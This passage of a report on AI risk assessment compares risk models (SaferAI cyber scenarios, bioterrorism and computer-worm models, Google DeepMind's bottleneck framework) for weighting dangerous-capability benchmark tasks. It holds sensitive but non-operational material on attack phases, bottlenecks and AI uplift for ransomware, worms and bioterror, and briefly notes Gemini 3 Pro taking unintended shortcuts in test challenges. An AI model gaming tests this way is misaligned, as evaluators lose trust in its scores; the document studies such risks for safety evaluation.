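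SaferAI's earlier pilot with the Cybench exercises exposed such a disagreement. In its scenario, a criminal group attacked a large US company, and the experts estimated only the chance that the group could create and install its malicious software. Murray and colleagues measured each exercise's difficulty by the fastest human team's solving time, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the five they chose. The two discussion groups already differed on the second exercise, and differed much more by the fourth. The three experts who answered in one group gave the criminals a 55% to 60% chance if they had an AI system that could solve the fourth exercise, while the two who answered in the other group both said 33%. Since the baseline was 25%, the first group expected about four times as much uplift as the second. Anyone using the pilot to set weights would have to decide which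 group to believe.

The experts disagreed partly because of how the question was posed. They asked how well defended the company was, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve an exercise every time or only once. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that scenarios need far more detail. The scenario descriptions in the later cyber study include, for example, the attackers' budget and the victim's revenue and level of security.

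### SaferAI's six-step method

The analysts first choose the scenarios by combining kinds of attacker, target and attack method. They grade attackers on the RAND research institute's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, favoured attacks that had been common, and kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They settled on nine scenarios with advice from four cybersecurity specialists.

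| Attackers | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Smaller firms | Payment fraud by email |
| Very small criminal groups | Data-rich organisations | Data theft and extortion |
| Very small criminal groups | Smaller firms | Theft of login details for resale |
| Crime syndicates | Financial and internet companies | Overloading online services |
| Crime syndicates | Smaller firms | Ransomware |
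| Crime syndicates | Large firms | Ransomware |
| Highly capable state-level groups | Smaller electricity companies | Sabotage |
| Highly capable state-level groups | Large electricity companies | Sabotage |
| Top state cyber units | Defence contractors | Espionage |

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock the victim's data and demand payment. The paired scenarios with smaller and larger targets are meant to show whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger and better-defended victims.

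Next, the analysts model each scenario using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They break the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics". They include a tactic only if failing at it would make the attack fail. As in the three-step attack, each step's probability assumes success at the previous step, so the steps don't have to be independent.

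The analysts also have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark and show more precisely where AI helps. But each expert may imagine a different way of carrying out a narrow step, and Murray and colleagues warn that the combined estimates may then not describe any attack that could really happen.

Some of these choices set a weight to zero before anyone has estimated anything. In several models, the steps of gathering information about targets and preparing tools have a 100% chance of success, on the reasoning that an attack cannot begin without them. Murray and colleagues expect AI to help with both, but they record the benefit as more attempts or better chances at later steps. A tester who looked only at each step's chance of success would therefore give no weight to information-gathering tasks, even if other parts of the model included a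 large benefit from AI's help with them.

The third part of the method is the baseline. For ransomware against smaller firms, the analysts began with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware services and assumed that about 200 were syndicates of the right size. They assumed that 40% of these syndicates attack firms of the chosen size, 40% of those use the chosen form of extortion, and 29% of those get in by the chosen route. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. Three methods of estimating how many attacks each group attempts a year gave 150, 350 and 400, and the analysts settled on 200. The probabilities of the steps multiply to 6.4%, and a successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, so the expected loss is about $100 million a year.

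Few of these numbers come from direct observation. Attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. One specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person. In the cyber study, they also acknowledge that reviewers who see a finished model may change its numbers too little.

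Fourth, the analysts chose key risk indicators. They wanted benchmarks that leading systems had not solved, that researchers trusted, that did not need another AI system to mark the answers, and that had tasks they could rank by difficulty. They picked Cybench and BountyBench from two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no built-in measure of difficulty, so the analysts had an AI system rank the tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. They then linked each factor in a model to one of the two benchmarks.

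Fifth, experts estimate every factor as they did in the pilot, assuming in turn that AI can solve harder and harder tasks. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss the results as a group and then revise their answers individually. A model with ten factors and five levels of difficulty requires 50 estimates per expert in each round. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine took part, all on the scenario of ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

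Finally, the analysts combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the expected loss. It repeats these steps thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the expected loss is. Each run uses only one expert because a person who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about others. If the computer mixed the experts, their high and low guesses would partly cancel out, and the result would look more certain than it is.

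The simulation can give a very different answer from multiplying best guesses. For ransomware against smaller firms, with the AI systems of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely values for the steps multiply to about 11%. But in 100,000 simulated draws, the most likely probability of a successful attack was 1.6%, and 90% of the draws fell between 0.4% and 15%. The simulated probability is lower because the ranges for several steps extend far below their most likely values, and one low value is enough to make the whole product low. The most likely expected loss was about $103 million a year, with a range of $9 million to $1.75 billion.

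### Which factors drive the increase

Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI. The lower level, "state of the art", is AI as of October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by then solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, and the best BountyBench result they knew of was 12.5%, by OpenAI's Codex coding agent with the o3 model. At the higher level, "saturation", AI can solve all the benchmark tasks in the risk models. AI systems have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the saturation results are probably the closer guide to the systems of late 2026.

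AI at the October 2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most for email fraud by amateurs. It lowered the estimates for the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The estimates rose again between the October 2025 level and saturation.

Murray and colleagues used the log-scale Shapley value to attribute the changes in risk to the four factors. No factor dominated across scenarios, and one that accounted for most of the increase in one scenario could contribute almost nothing in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that attackers who try more often need more infrastructure and are more likely to be caught. Some of the human experts also doubted that groups would want to attract so much attention. If these experts are right, tasks that measure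 how much of an attacker's work AI can do deserve less weight than one might expect, at least where saving that work only allows more attempts.

The study's summary and results section differ on which steps AI helps with most. The summary lists initial access (getting into the victim's network), execution (running the attackers' own software there), and impact (carrying out the intended damage). The results section adds lateral movement (spreading to other machines) and privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions). A tester who relied on the summary might give these last two little weight.

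Even these five do not form a consistent pattern. Initial access was one of the most important steps in many scenarios at the October 2025 level, but its contribution was negative in others. Murray and colleagues also enter a zero for any step that a scenario leaves out, so an average over the nine scenarios would treat a step that the attack does not need the same as one that AI does not help with. Converting each scenario's shares into dollars before adding them up, as in the two-pathway example, would be a better way to get a single set of weights.

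The negative contributions have two explanations. One is that AI might hinder attackers. In the espionage scenario, where all four factors fell at the October 2025 level, the simulated experts argued that the tools of the time could mislead highly skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is statistical. The simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this alone can lower an average.

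The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. For quantities such as damage, the study uses a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $10 million but could be anything from zero to $100 million. The average is $23.3 million. A simulated expert predicts that AI would make attacks slightly more damaging, and gives a most likely value of $12 million with a range of $8 million to $16 million. The average falls by almost half, to $12 million, even though the most likely value has risen by a fifth.

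If AI also doubles the probability of success, the log-scale shares are 51% for success and −49% for damage. Comparing the best guesses instead would give 79% and 21%. The width of a range can therefore change the sign of a task's weight. Setting negative weights to zero would only hide the problem, since the same effect can also shrink a positive contribution. It would be better for the same estimators to set the ranges with and without AI, so that a habit of giving narrow ranges affects both.

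### Human experts and simulated experts

Ransomware against smaller firms is the only scenario with estimates from both humans and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the two estimates of how much AI increases total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

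This gap would shift weight between the factors. Suppose there are ten criminal groups at baseline, and both human and simulated experts expect AI to raise the probability of success by half. If the human experts expect the number of groups to grow to 30, that growth accounts for 73% of the log-scale increase. If the simulated experts' figure is half as large, at 15 groups, the share falls to 50%, and if it is 70% lower, at nine groups, the share is −21%. Eight of the nine models depend entirely on simulated experts. If the same gap exists in those eight, they give too much weight to the steps of an attack and too little to whatever draws in new attackers.

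The agreement on probabilities is also of limited reassurance, because small differences in probability can produce large differences in weight. In this scenario, the simulated experts thought that AI at the October 2025 level would raise the chance of completing lateral movement from 65% to about 70%. If their estimate were 6% lower, at about 66%, the increase would be about 1 percentage point instead of 5, and the step's contribution would fall by about four fifths.

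In other checks by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts' estimates rose when the AI system could solve harder tasks, and responded sensibly to stronger attackers and better defences. The estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. In the cyber study, too, they resembled those of the more cautious humans. An analyst who relies on them may therefore be taking one side in an unresolved disagreement among humans.

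The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. This could mean that the question has a clear answer, or that five characters played by the same AI system are not very different from one another. Sometimes the simulated experts expected less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said that it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI, which one would expect when people estimate the effects of something they have never seen. The simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

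The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to one factor. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The whole group could also be wrong, since there are no data on how AI with a given benchmark score affects real attacks.

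In some cases, the experts' reasons are more informative than their numbers. On the number of attackers, some argued that the main obstacles for newcomers are getting accepted by an established criminal service and building the reputation that makes victims believe their threats. AI that is good at hacking would help with neither. Others expected new groups to work independently, especially where the police are weak. If the first view is correct, technical tasks should get almost no weight for attracting new attackers, whereas on the second view, attracting new attackers could be one of the main reasons to test those tasks.

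The experts also disagreed strongly about whether a system that does well on hacking exercises would be better at persuading victims to pay. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, and Murray and colleagues call Cybench a less than ideal match for this factor. They used it because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and strong encryption might give criminals more bargaining power.

### From factors to benchmark weights

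Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks deserve attention first. Weights are also relative, so an error that affects every factor equally cancels out. The study's main errors would remain, because they affect quantities more than probabilities and some ranges more than others.

A rough conversion for ransomware against smaller firms shows what the weights might look like. The table uses the baseline best guesses and the simulated experts' most likely values. Damage combines recovery costs and expected ransom payments. The last two columns give each factor's share of the increase on the log scale. The study's own attribution uses averages, so it would give different shares.

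| Factor | Baseline | October 2025 AI | Saturation | Share, October 2025 | Share, saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 | 21% | 34% |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 | 8% | 13% |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% | 11% | 15% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% | 23% | 11% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% | 9% | 5% |
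| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% | 4% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 | 13% | 9% |

Execution has the largest share at the October 2025 level, but the number of groups has by far the largest share at saturation. The shares are also very uncertain. The best guess for execution rises by 11 percentage points with October 2025 AI, but the simulated experts' range for the new value is 10% to 92%.

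Each factor's share then goes to its benchmark. In this scenario, BountyBench is the indicator for the number of groups, attempts, initial access, execution and privilege escalation, and Cybench is the indicator for the other factors. BountyBench would therefore get 74% of the weight at the October 2025 level and 83% at saturation.

Much of that comes from Murray and colleagues' decision to link the number of groups to BountyBench. They chose BountyBench because they expect the number of groups to depend on how well AI helps with the early steps of an attack. If they had linked it to Cybench instead, and the estimates had stayed the same, Cybench's weight at saturation would have been 52% rather than 17%. Using both benchmarks for each factor would avoid the choice, but with five difficulty levels per benchmark, the experts would have to consider 25 combinations per factor instead of five.

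Going from a benchmark to its individual tasks is harder still, because the models describe an AI system only by the hardest task it can solve, and real systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. Codex had solved five BountyBench tasks, which came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in the study's difficulty ranking of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the analysts treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, and the other three tasks it had solved were harder.

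A risk model built this way can show how much the expected loss rises from one difficulty level to the next, but not whether one task matters more than another of the same difficulty, which testers most need to know when weighting tasks. To compare such tasks, the experts would have to consider systems with different combinations of skills, such as one that is good at getting into networks but poor at spreading through them.

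Other simplifications affect some weights more than others. Attackers may use the same tactic several times in one attack, but the experts have to give one probability that covers every use. The models treat each step as either succeeding or failing, so they leave out attackers who get in but leave traces that make a later step harder. They also assume that defences stay the same however capable AI becomes, and that attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past a developer's safeguards. A single factor would lower the expected loss without changing how the weights are divided among the steps, but safeguards that block help with some steps more than others would change both the expected loss and the division of weights.

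The study may understate the weight of damage more than that of any other factor. The experts estimated average damage and their uncertainty about it, but people struggle to account for rare, extreme losses when estimating an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such losses separately. If AI makes the worst attacks much worse but leaves typical ones almost unchanged, the experts' averages may hardly change, and tasks that measure this ability would then get almost no weight.

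## Weights from the number of people able to cause harm

In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, AI that could solve every benchmark task raised the risk more by increasing the number of criminal groups than by helping with any single step of the attack. Some analysts build their whole model around the number of potential attackers. They estimate how many people could cause a harm, how many of those would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow. They base many of these estimates on past cases and leave out the list of attack steps.

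The approach suits harms that few people can cause and almost nobody wants to. Suppose that one able person in ten million tries to cause mass death in a given year. If 10,000 people are able, an attempt comes about once in a thousand years. If 10 million are able, one comes about every year. A capability then matters mainly because it enlarges the group:

added expected loss per year = people newly able × share willing to try in a year × probability of success × loss per success

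This is the earlier formula for expected loss, with the number of attempts split into the number of people able to cause harm and their willingness to do so. A capability's weight is still its share of the total added loss. If every attempt has the same chance of success and causes the same loss, the chance and the loss cancel, and the weight depends only on how many people the capability enables and how willing they are.

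### The bioterrorism model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses such a model to estimate the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. Here, a lone attacker means one to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

The model multiplies six numbers:

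- the people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside one
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic
- the deaths if it does

The main AI scenario assumes two test results. In a trial, the share of science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza is 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. In a separate study, STEM graduates write attack plans with AI's help, and judges rate the plans as satisfactory.

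The last three rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Share who overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing per million per year, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Willing per million per year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
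| Attempts by able people per 1,000 years, baseline | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Attempts by able people per 1,000 years, with AI | 12.1 | 34.3 | 10.4 |
| Share of the increase | 12% | 67% | 20% |

Righetti puts the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic at 20%. Multiplying the number of attempts per year by this chance gives an annual probability of 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI, close to the published 0.15% and 1.0%. In the published results, the number of people able to cause harm rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the people added belong to the less willing groups. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per death, the additional 12,000 deaths cost about $100 billion a year.

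The report labels the row for practical obstacles as the share of people who would be stopped, but the arithmetic works only if it is the share who get through. The inputs also give about twice the published number of deaths. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, they give about 4,000 a year at baseline and 28,000 with AI. The published figures are medians of simulated results, and a small chance of an enormous epidemic pulls the average well above the median. Expected loss is an average, so the inputs imply an increase of about 24,000 deaths a year, worth over $200 billion. As before, changing the loss figure within a single pathway hardly affects the weights.

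### Which inputs drive the increase

PhDs account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, but STEM graduates account for two thirds of the increase. The trial result alone, a rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, brings the annual probability to 0.47%, about a third of the way to the full scenario. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that the same AI would double the PhDs' success rate and raise everyone else's tenfold, and that people in the two less-trained groups would be twice as willing to try.

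If laboratory skill and willingness are the two causes, the Shapley value attributes 75% of the increase to skill and 25% to willingness. Tests of AI capabilities don't measure willingness, but it interacts strongly with skill. Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million, but exceed 100,000 if both rise.

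Help with planning gets no weight in this calculation, although it is one of the two capabilities that define the scenario. The calculation assumes that the same share of people overcome the practical obstacles with and without AI, because Righetti expects two effects to cancel. AI makes planning easier, but the people who need its help in the laboratory are probably less able than those who could have succeeded alone. Comparing the baseline with the full scenario therefore does not show how much the planning help adds. If only 13% of the newly able STEM graduates and others would overcome the obstacles without planning help, removing it would cut the increase in risk by 42%. To find a capability's weight, the tester has to compare the full scenario with one in which AI lacks only that capability.

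The tester must also decide which group's improvement a test score represents. If AI raised each group's laboratory success rate by 10 percentage points, and willingness stayed at its baseline, PhDs would account for 4% of the added risk, STEM graduates for 22% and others for 74%. If AI instead doubled each group's success rate, the shares would be 74%, 19% and 6%. The earlier choice between equal percentage-point changes and equal relative changes therefore reverses the ranking of the groups. Trials with people from each group would let the tester measure AI's effect instead of assuming it.

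### Where the inputs come from

Righetti combines surveys and interviews with reference classes (sets of comparable past events). The comparisons for the practical obstacles include 32 plots to assassinate a US president, two of which injured or killed the target, and 23 elaborate heists, 18 of which succeeded. These suggest that 6% to 78% of capable attackers would overcome the obstacles.

Willingness is much less certain. Past cases of people seeking biological and similar weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year, the rate of attempts on US presidents suggests 0.1, and survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti chose 0.03. An error in one group's figure would change the weights. For example, if STEM graduates were ten times as willing as Righetti assumes, their share of the increase would rise from 67% to 95%.

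The time an attack takes also limits how many people can carry it out. Of the would-be attackers who put in at least a month of effort, Righetti estimates that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. AI that cut the time needed from a year to six months would therefore double the number who last long enough, even if it taught them only what they could have learned alone. An exam that records only correct answers would not measure this effect.

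In a more severe scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. This doesn't increase the number of people able to cause harm, so a tester who counted only newly able people would give the capability no weight. But Righetti raises the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The published annual probability becomes 1.3%, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, an increase over the baseline worth about $440 billion. On the published death figures, this capability accounts for 11% of the total increase if the analyst adds it first and 76% if last. Its Shapley value is 43%.

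Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year in the main scenario, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have drawn their answers towards it. A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, included 46 specialists who had not read it. Their median estimate for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several levels of capability. This fivefold rise is similar to Righetti's sevenfold one, but only partly confirms it, because the survey covered a different event and Righetti used its answers for some of the inputs.

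### The computer-worm model

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) applies the same approach to worms that destroy data. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making a highly damaging worm is developing an "elite exploit", their term for code that can take control of widely used systems without any action by the user.

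They divide attackers into five classes. For each class, capability is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker could make such a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release a worm if able. The model combines the classes as follows:

probability of an attack = 1 − product over classes of (1 − capability × willingness)

expected loss = probability of an attack × damage

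Adding the classes' probabilities instead would double-count years in which more than one class attacks. The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack could prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

The table gives Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates before any further improvement in AI. The numbers of attackers come from their survey. Capability is the product of the last two columns.

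| Attackers | Number | Willingness | Can develop the exploit | Can do the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | about 1 million | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Teams of about ten | 100–1,000 | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| Capable states | 10–50 | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Most capable states | about 5 | 3% | 95% | 100% |

The attackers most willing to release a worm are the least able to make one. By these estimates, the chance of an attack in a year is 4.2%, and states account for almost all of it.

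In the AI scenario, a trial finds that AI enables 25% of individual professionals to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. If nothing else changes, the annual probability rises to only 5.8%, because few individual professionals could do the remaining work. If AI made that work easy for them too, the probability would be about 25%. Halstead and Righetti think AI that is good at developing exploits would probably also be good at the remaining work, since both depend on general coding ability. A tester who attributed the whole increase to the exploit tasks would also be counting AI's help with the remaining work, which is a separate capability.

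The model has no separate number for the size of each class, and Halstead and Righetti say in a note that it might have been better to include one. Leaving it out changes the weights. If professionals decide independently, an 85% chance that at least one is willing means that about 1.9 are willing on average. Suppose that 2% of professionals can make a worm, because 25% can develop the exploit and 8% of those can do the rest. Then an average of 0.038 professionals are both able and willing, so the chance of an attack is 3.7%. The model instead multiplies 2% by 85% and gets 1.7%. The same correction can more than quadruple the chance for hobbyists, but it makes almost no difference for the most capable states. The model's method is right if everyone in a class gains the ability together, but if only some do, it gives too little weight to capabilities that help large groups.

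### What the worm survey found

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in two rounds between July 2025 and January 2026. Eight experts answered the first round and four answered the second, along with 13 superforecasters in each. The respondents read a shortened draft that left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities.

Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, assuming anyone could use the AI without safeguards. Their median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The risk model gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counts only the first attack.

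Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement on the size of the risk but much less on where it comes from, so people who agree on the total may still disagree on the weights. They put the chance that any team of about ten would be willing to release a worm at 4%, while the median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. Estimates of these teams' ability to develop an exploit also varied, from 1% among experts to 25% among superforecasters. Multiplying each group's median answers attributes about 2% of the baseline risk to such teams on Halstead and Righetti's figures, less than 0.1% on the experts' and 40% on the superforecasters'.

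The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model brought a large improvement in exploit development in 2026.

### Short models compared with step-by-step models

The bioterrorism model needs 14 estimates for its baseline and the worm model 16, far fewer than SaferAI's step-by-step models. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasting research in which simple models generally did at least as well as complex ones, especially when data were scarce. Extra parameters are often correlated, which can compound errors, and they give the analyst more choices that outsiders can't easily check. A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* goes further and asks whether experts would do just as well by estimating the annual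 risk directly from a list of the AI system's abilities. A direct estimate may be as accurate, but it has no separate parts from which a tester could calculate weights.

Short models are also easier to compare with history, at least for worms. Of the 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, 13 happened before 2005, when individual hackers could still launch them. Defences then improved, and such attacks became rare. In April 2017, elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency leaked, and within about two months North Korea had used them in the WannaCry worm and Russia in NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The leak was close to a natural experiment on the number of people able to launch such attacks, and it supports their view that exploits had been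 the main obstacle. It also suggests that exploits alone are not enough, because no hobbyist is known to have launched a comparable attack while the leaked code still worked on most systems.

The bioterrorism model is harder to test. Even with a 1% annual probability of an epidemic, there would be a 61% chance of none in 50 years, so we can barely distinguish the baseline from the AI scenario using the historical record. Willingness is slightly easier to check. If the baseline rates applied to everyone in the three groups, including people who could not succeed, about 80 people would have tried between 1993 and 2024. Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents in that period. The records may miss most attempts, or the assumed rates may be too high. People may also seldom try what they know they can't do, in which case AI that made success possible would increase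 willingness as well.

A common unit lets a company divide weight between whole tests. Comparing the $100 billion increase in the main bioterrorism scenario with the $1 billion to $10 billion from the worm model would give the exploit test 1% to 9% of the combined weight. This comparison is rough because the biological figure counts only deaths and the worm figure counts only economic damage. Each model also covers only one pathway, and the same capabilities could cause harm in other ways.

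Short models give little guidance on how to weight the questions within a test. They use one number for laboratory success, which covers following instructions, working out why an experiment failed and manual skill. If a biology test has 40 questions about instructions and ten about failed experiments, the model supplies a weight only for the whole test, so the number of questions still determines how much each skill counts. The worm model likewise has one number for finding a software flaw and writing the code that exploits it, which Halstead and Righetti describe as distinct tasks that need different skills. A step-by-step model could estimate each separately. Researchers could also get this detail from the trials by recording where people without AI get stuck and which of those obstacles AI removes.

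## Weights concentrated on bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step whose difficulty or cost most limits how often attackers complete a pathway. If most attackers get stuck at the same few steps, a tester can concentrate on those steps and give the others little or no weight. Help with the other steps matters less because they have less room for improvement, as risk achievement worth shows for steps that attackers already complete most of the time. Similarly, if a step takes up 5% of an attack's budget, AI help with that step can reduce the total cost by at most 5%.

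Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, apply this argument to the tests at Google DeepMind. They think the main danger is that AI could make it much easier to carry out stages of an attack that have been expensive, slow or impossible for less skilled attackers. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for example, can take specialists months. They also want test results to help defenders see which of their defences need work, which a high score on a hacking exercise does not show.

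### How Google DeepMind finds and tests bottlenecks

The framework starts with a set of representative attacks, which Rodriguez and colleagues compare to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, and on the group's records of other incidents. They selected seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malicious software and the use of previously unknown flaws.

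Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, first in detailed incident data and then through a survey. They chose 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards and asked ten Google specialists in attacking computer systems what it would cost to repeat them. Each specialist studied two attacks and estimated the days of work and direct expenses that each phase would require from a Google expert of median skill without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

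The phases come from a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin.

| Phase | What attackers do | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Study the target | 7 of 13 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Prepare their tools | 9 of 13 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Get the tools to the target | 4 of 13 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Take advantage of a flaw | 4 of 13 | 10% | $19,300 |
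| Installation | Establish lasting access | 2 of 13 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Direct the machines they have taken over | 3 of 13 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steal, spy or destroy | 5 of 13 | 18% | $525,000 |

By this definition, the average attack has between two and three bottlenecks. The 10% cut-off is fairly low, since seven equally expensive phases would each account for about 14% of the cost and so all count as bottlenecks.

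Excluding SolarWinds, a state espionage operation from 2020, lowers the average cost of the last phase from $525,000 to $16,500 and its average share from 18% to 11%. A tester who weighted phases by average dollar cost with SolarWinds included would give the last phase 63% of the weight and weaponization 25%. Average shares are a better guide to how often people will launch an attack, because saving $100,000 matters more when the attack costs $200,000 than when it costs $5 million. But a simple average counts all 13 attacks equally, so a tester interested in expected loss should give more weight to the kinds of attack that cause more of it.

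The survey's standard attacker is highly skilled. A phase that takes a Google expert a week may stop an amateur completely, so the cost shares could miss the bottleneck for the people AI would help most. The estimates also describe successful attacks. If most attackers get caught at a cheap step, its cost share will be small even though it stops many attacks.

In the framework, installation and command and control together take only about 10% of the average cost, so weighting by cost would nearly exclude them. Yet Rodriguez and colleagues warn that other tests neglect AI's potential to help attackers avoid detection and keep their access, abilities that matter mainly in those two phases. The cost figure and the warning could both be right if staying hidden costs little but often decides whether an attack succeeds.

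To test the bottleneck skills, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that develops security tests. In each one, the AI system has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated system. According to the results section, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. According to the introduction, it solved 12, none of them hard. Its success rates were 40% for staying hidden, 30% for developing malicious software, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not help significantly with high-impact attacks.

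To get a single cost-weighted score, a tester would have to match these four skills to the seven phases. Weaponization is the hardest to place because it can include both writing malicious software and turning a flaw into a working exploit. Suppose the tester matches reconnaissance to information gathering, exploitation to exploiting flaws, and the two phases of lasting access and control to staying hidden. Suppose the tester also leaves out the other two phases because no skill matches them. The score is then 23% if weaponization counts as malicious software and 12% if it counts as exploiting flaws.

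Google DeepMind continued to use the framework in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for which analysts estimated the cost of each phase of past attacks and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. They treated the challenges as a proxy for how much, on average, an AI system would reduce attackers' costs. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found unintended shortcuts in two of them, but experts thought it could probably have solved both in the intended way.

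That result put Gemini 3 Pro above the company's alert threshold, which gives early warning that a model may be approaching a critical capability level. A model reaches the critical level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level because it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish.

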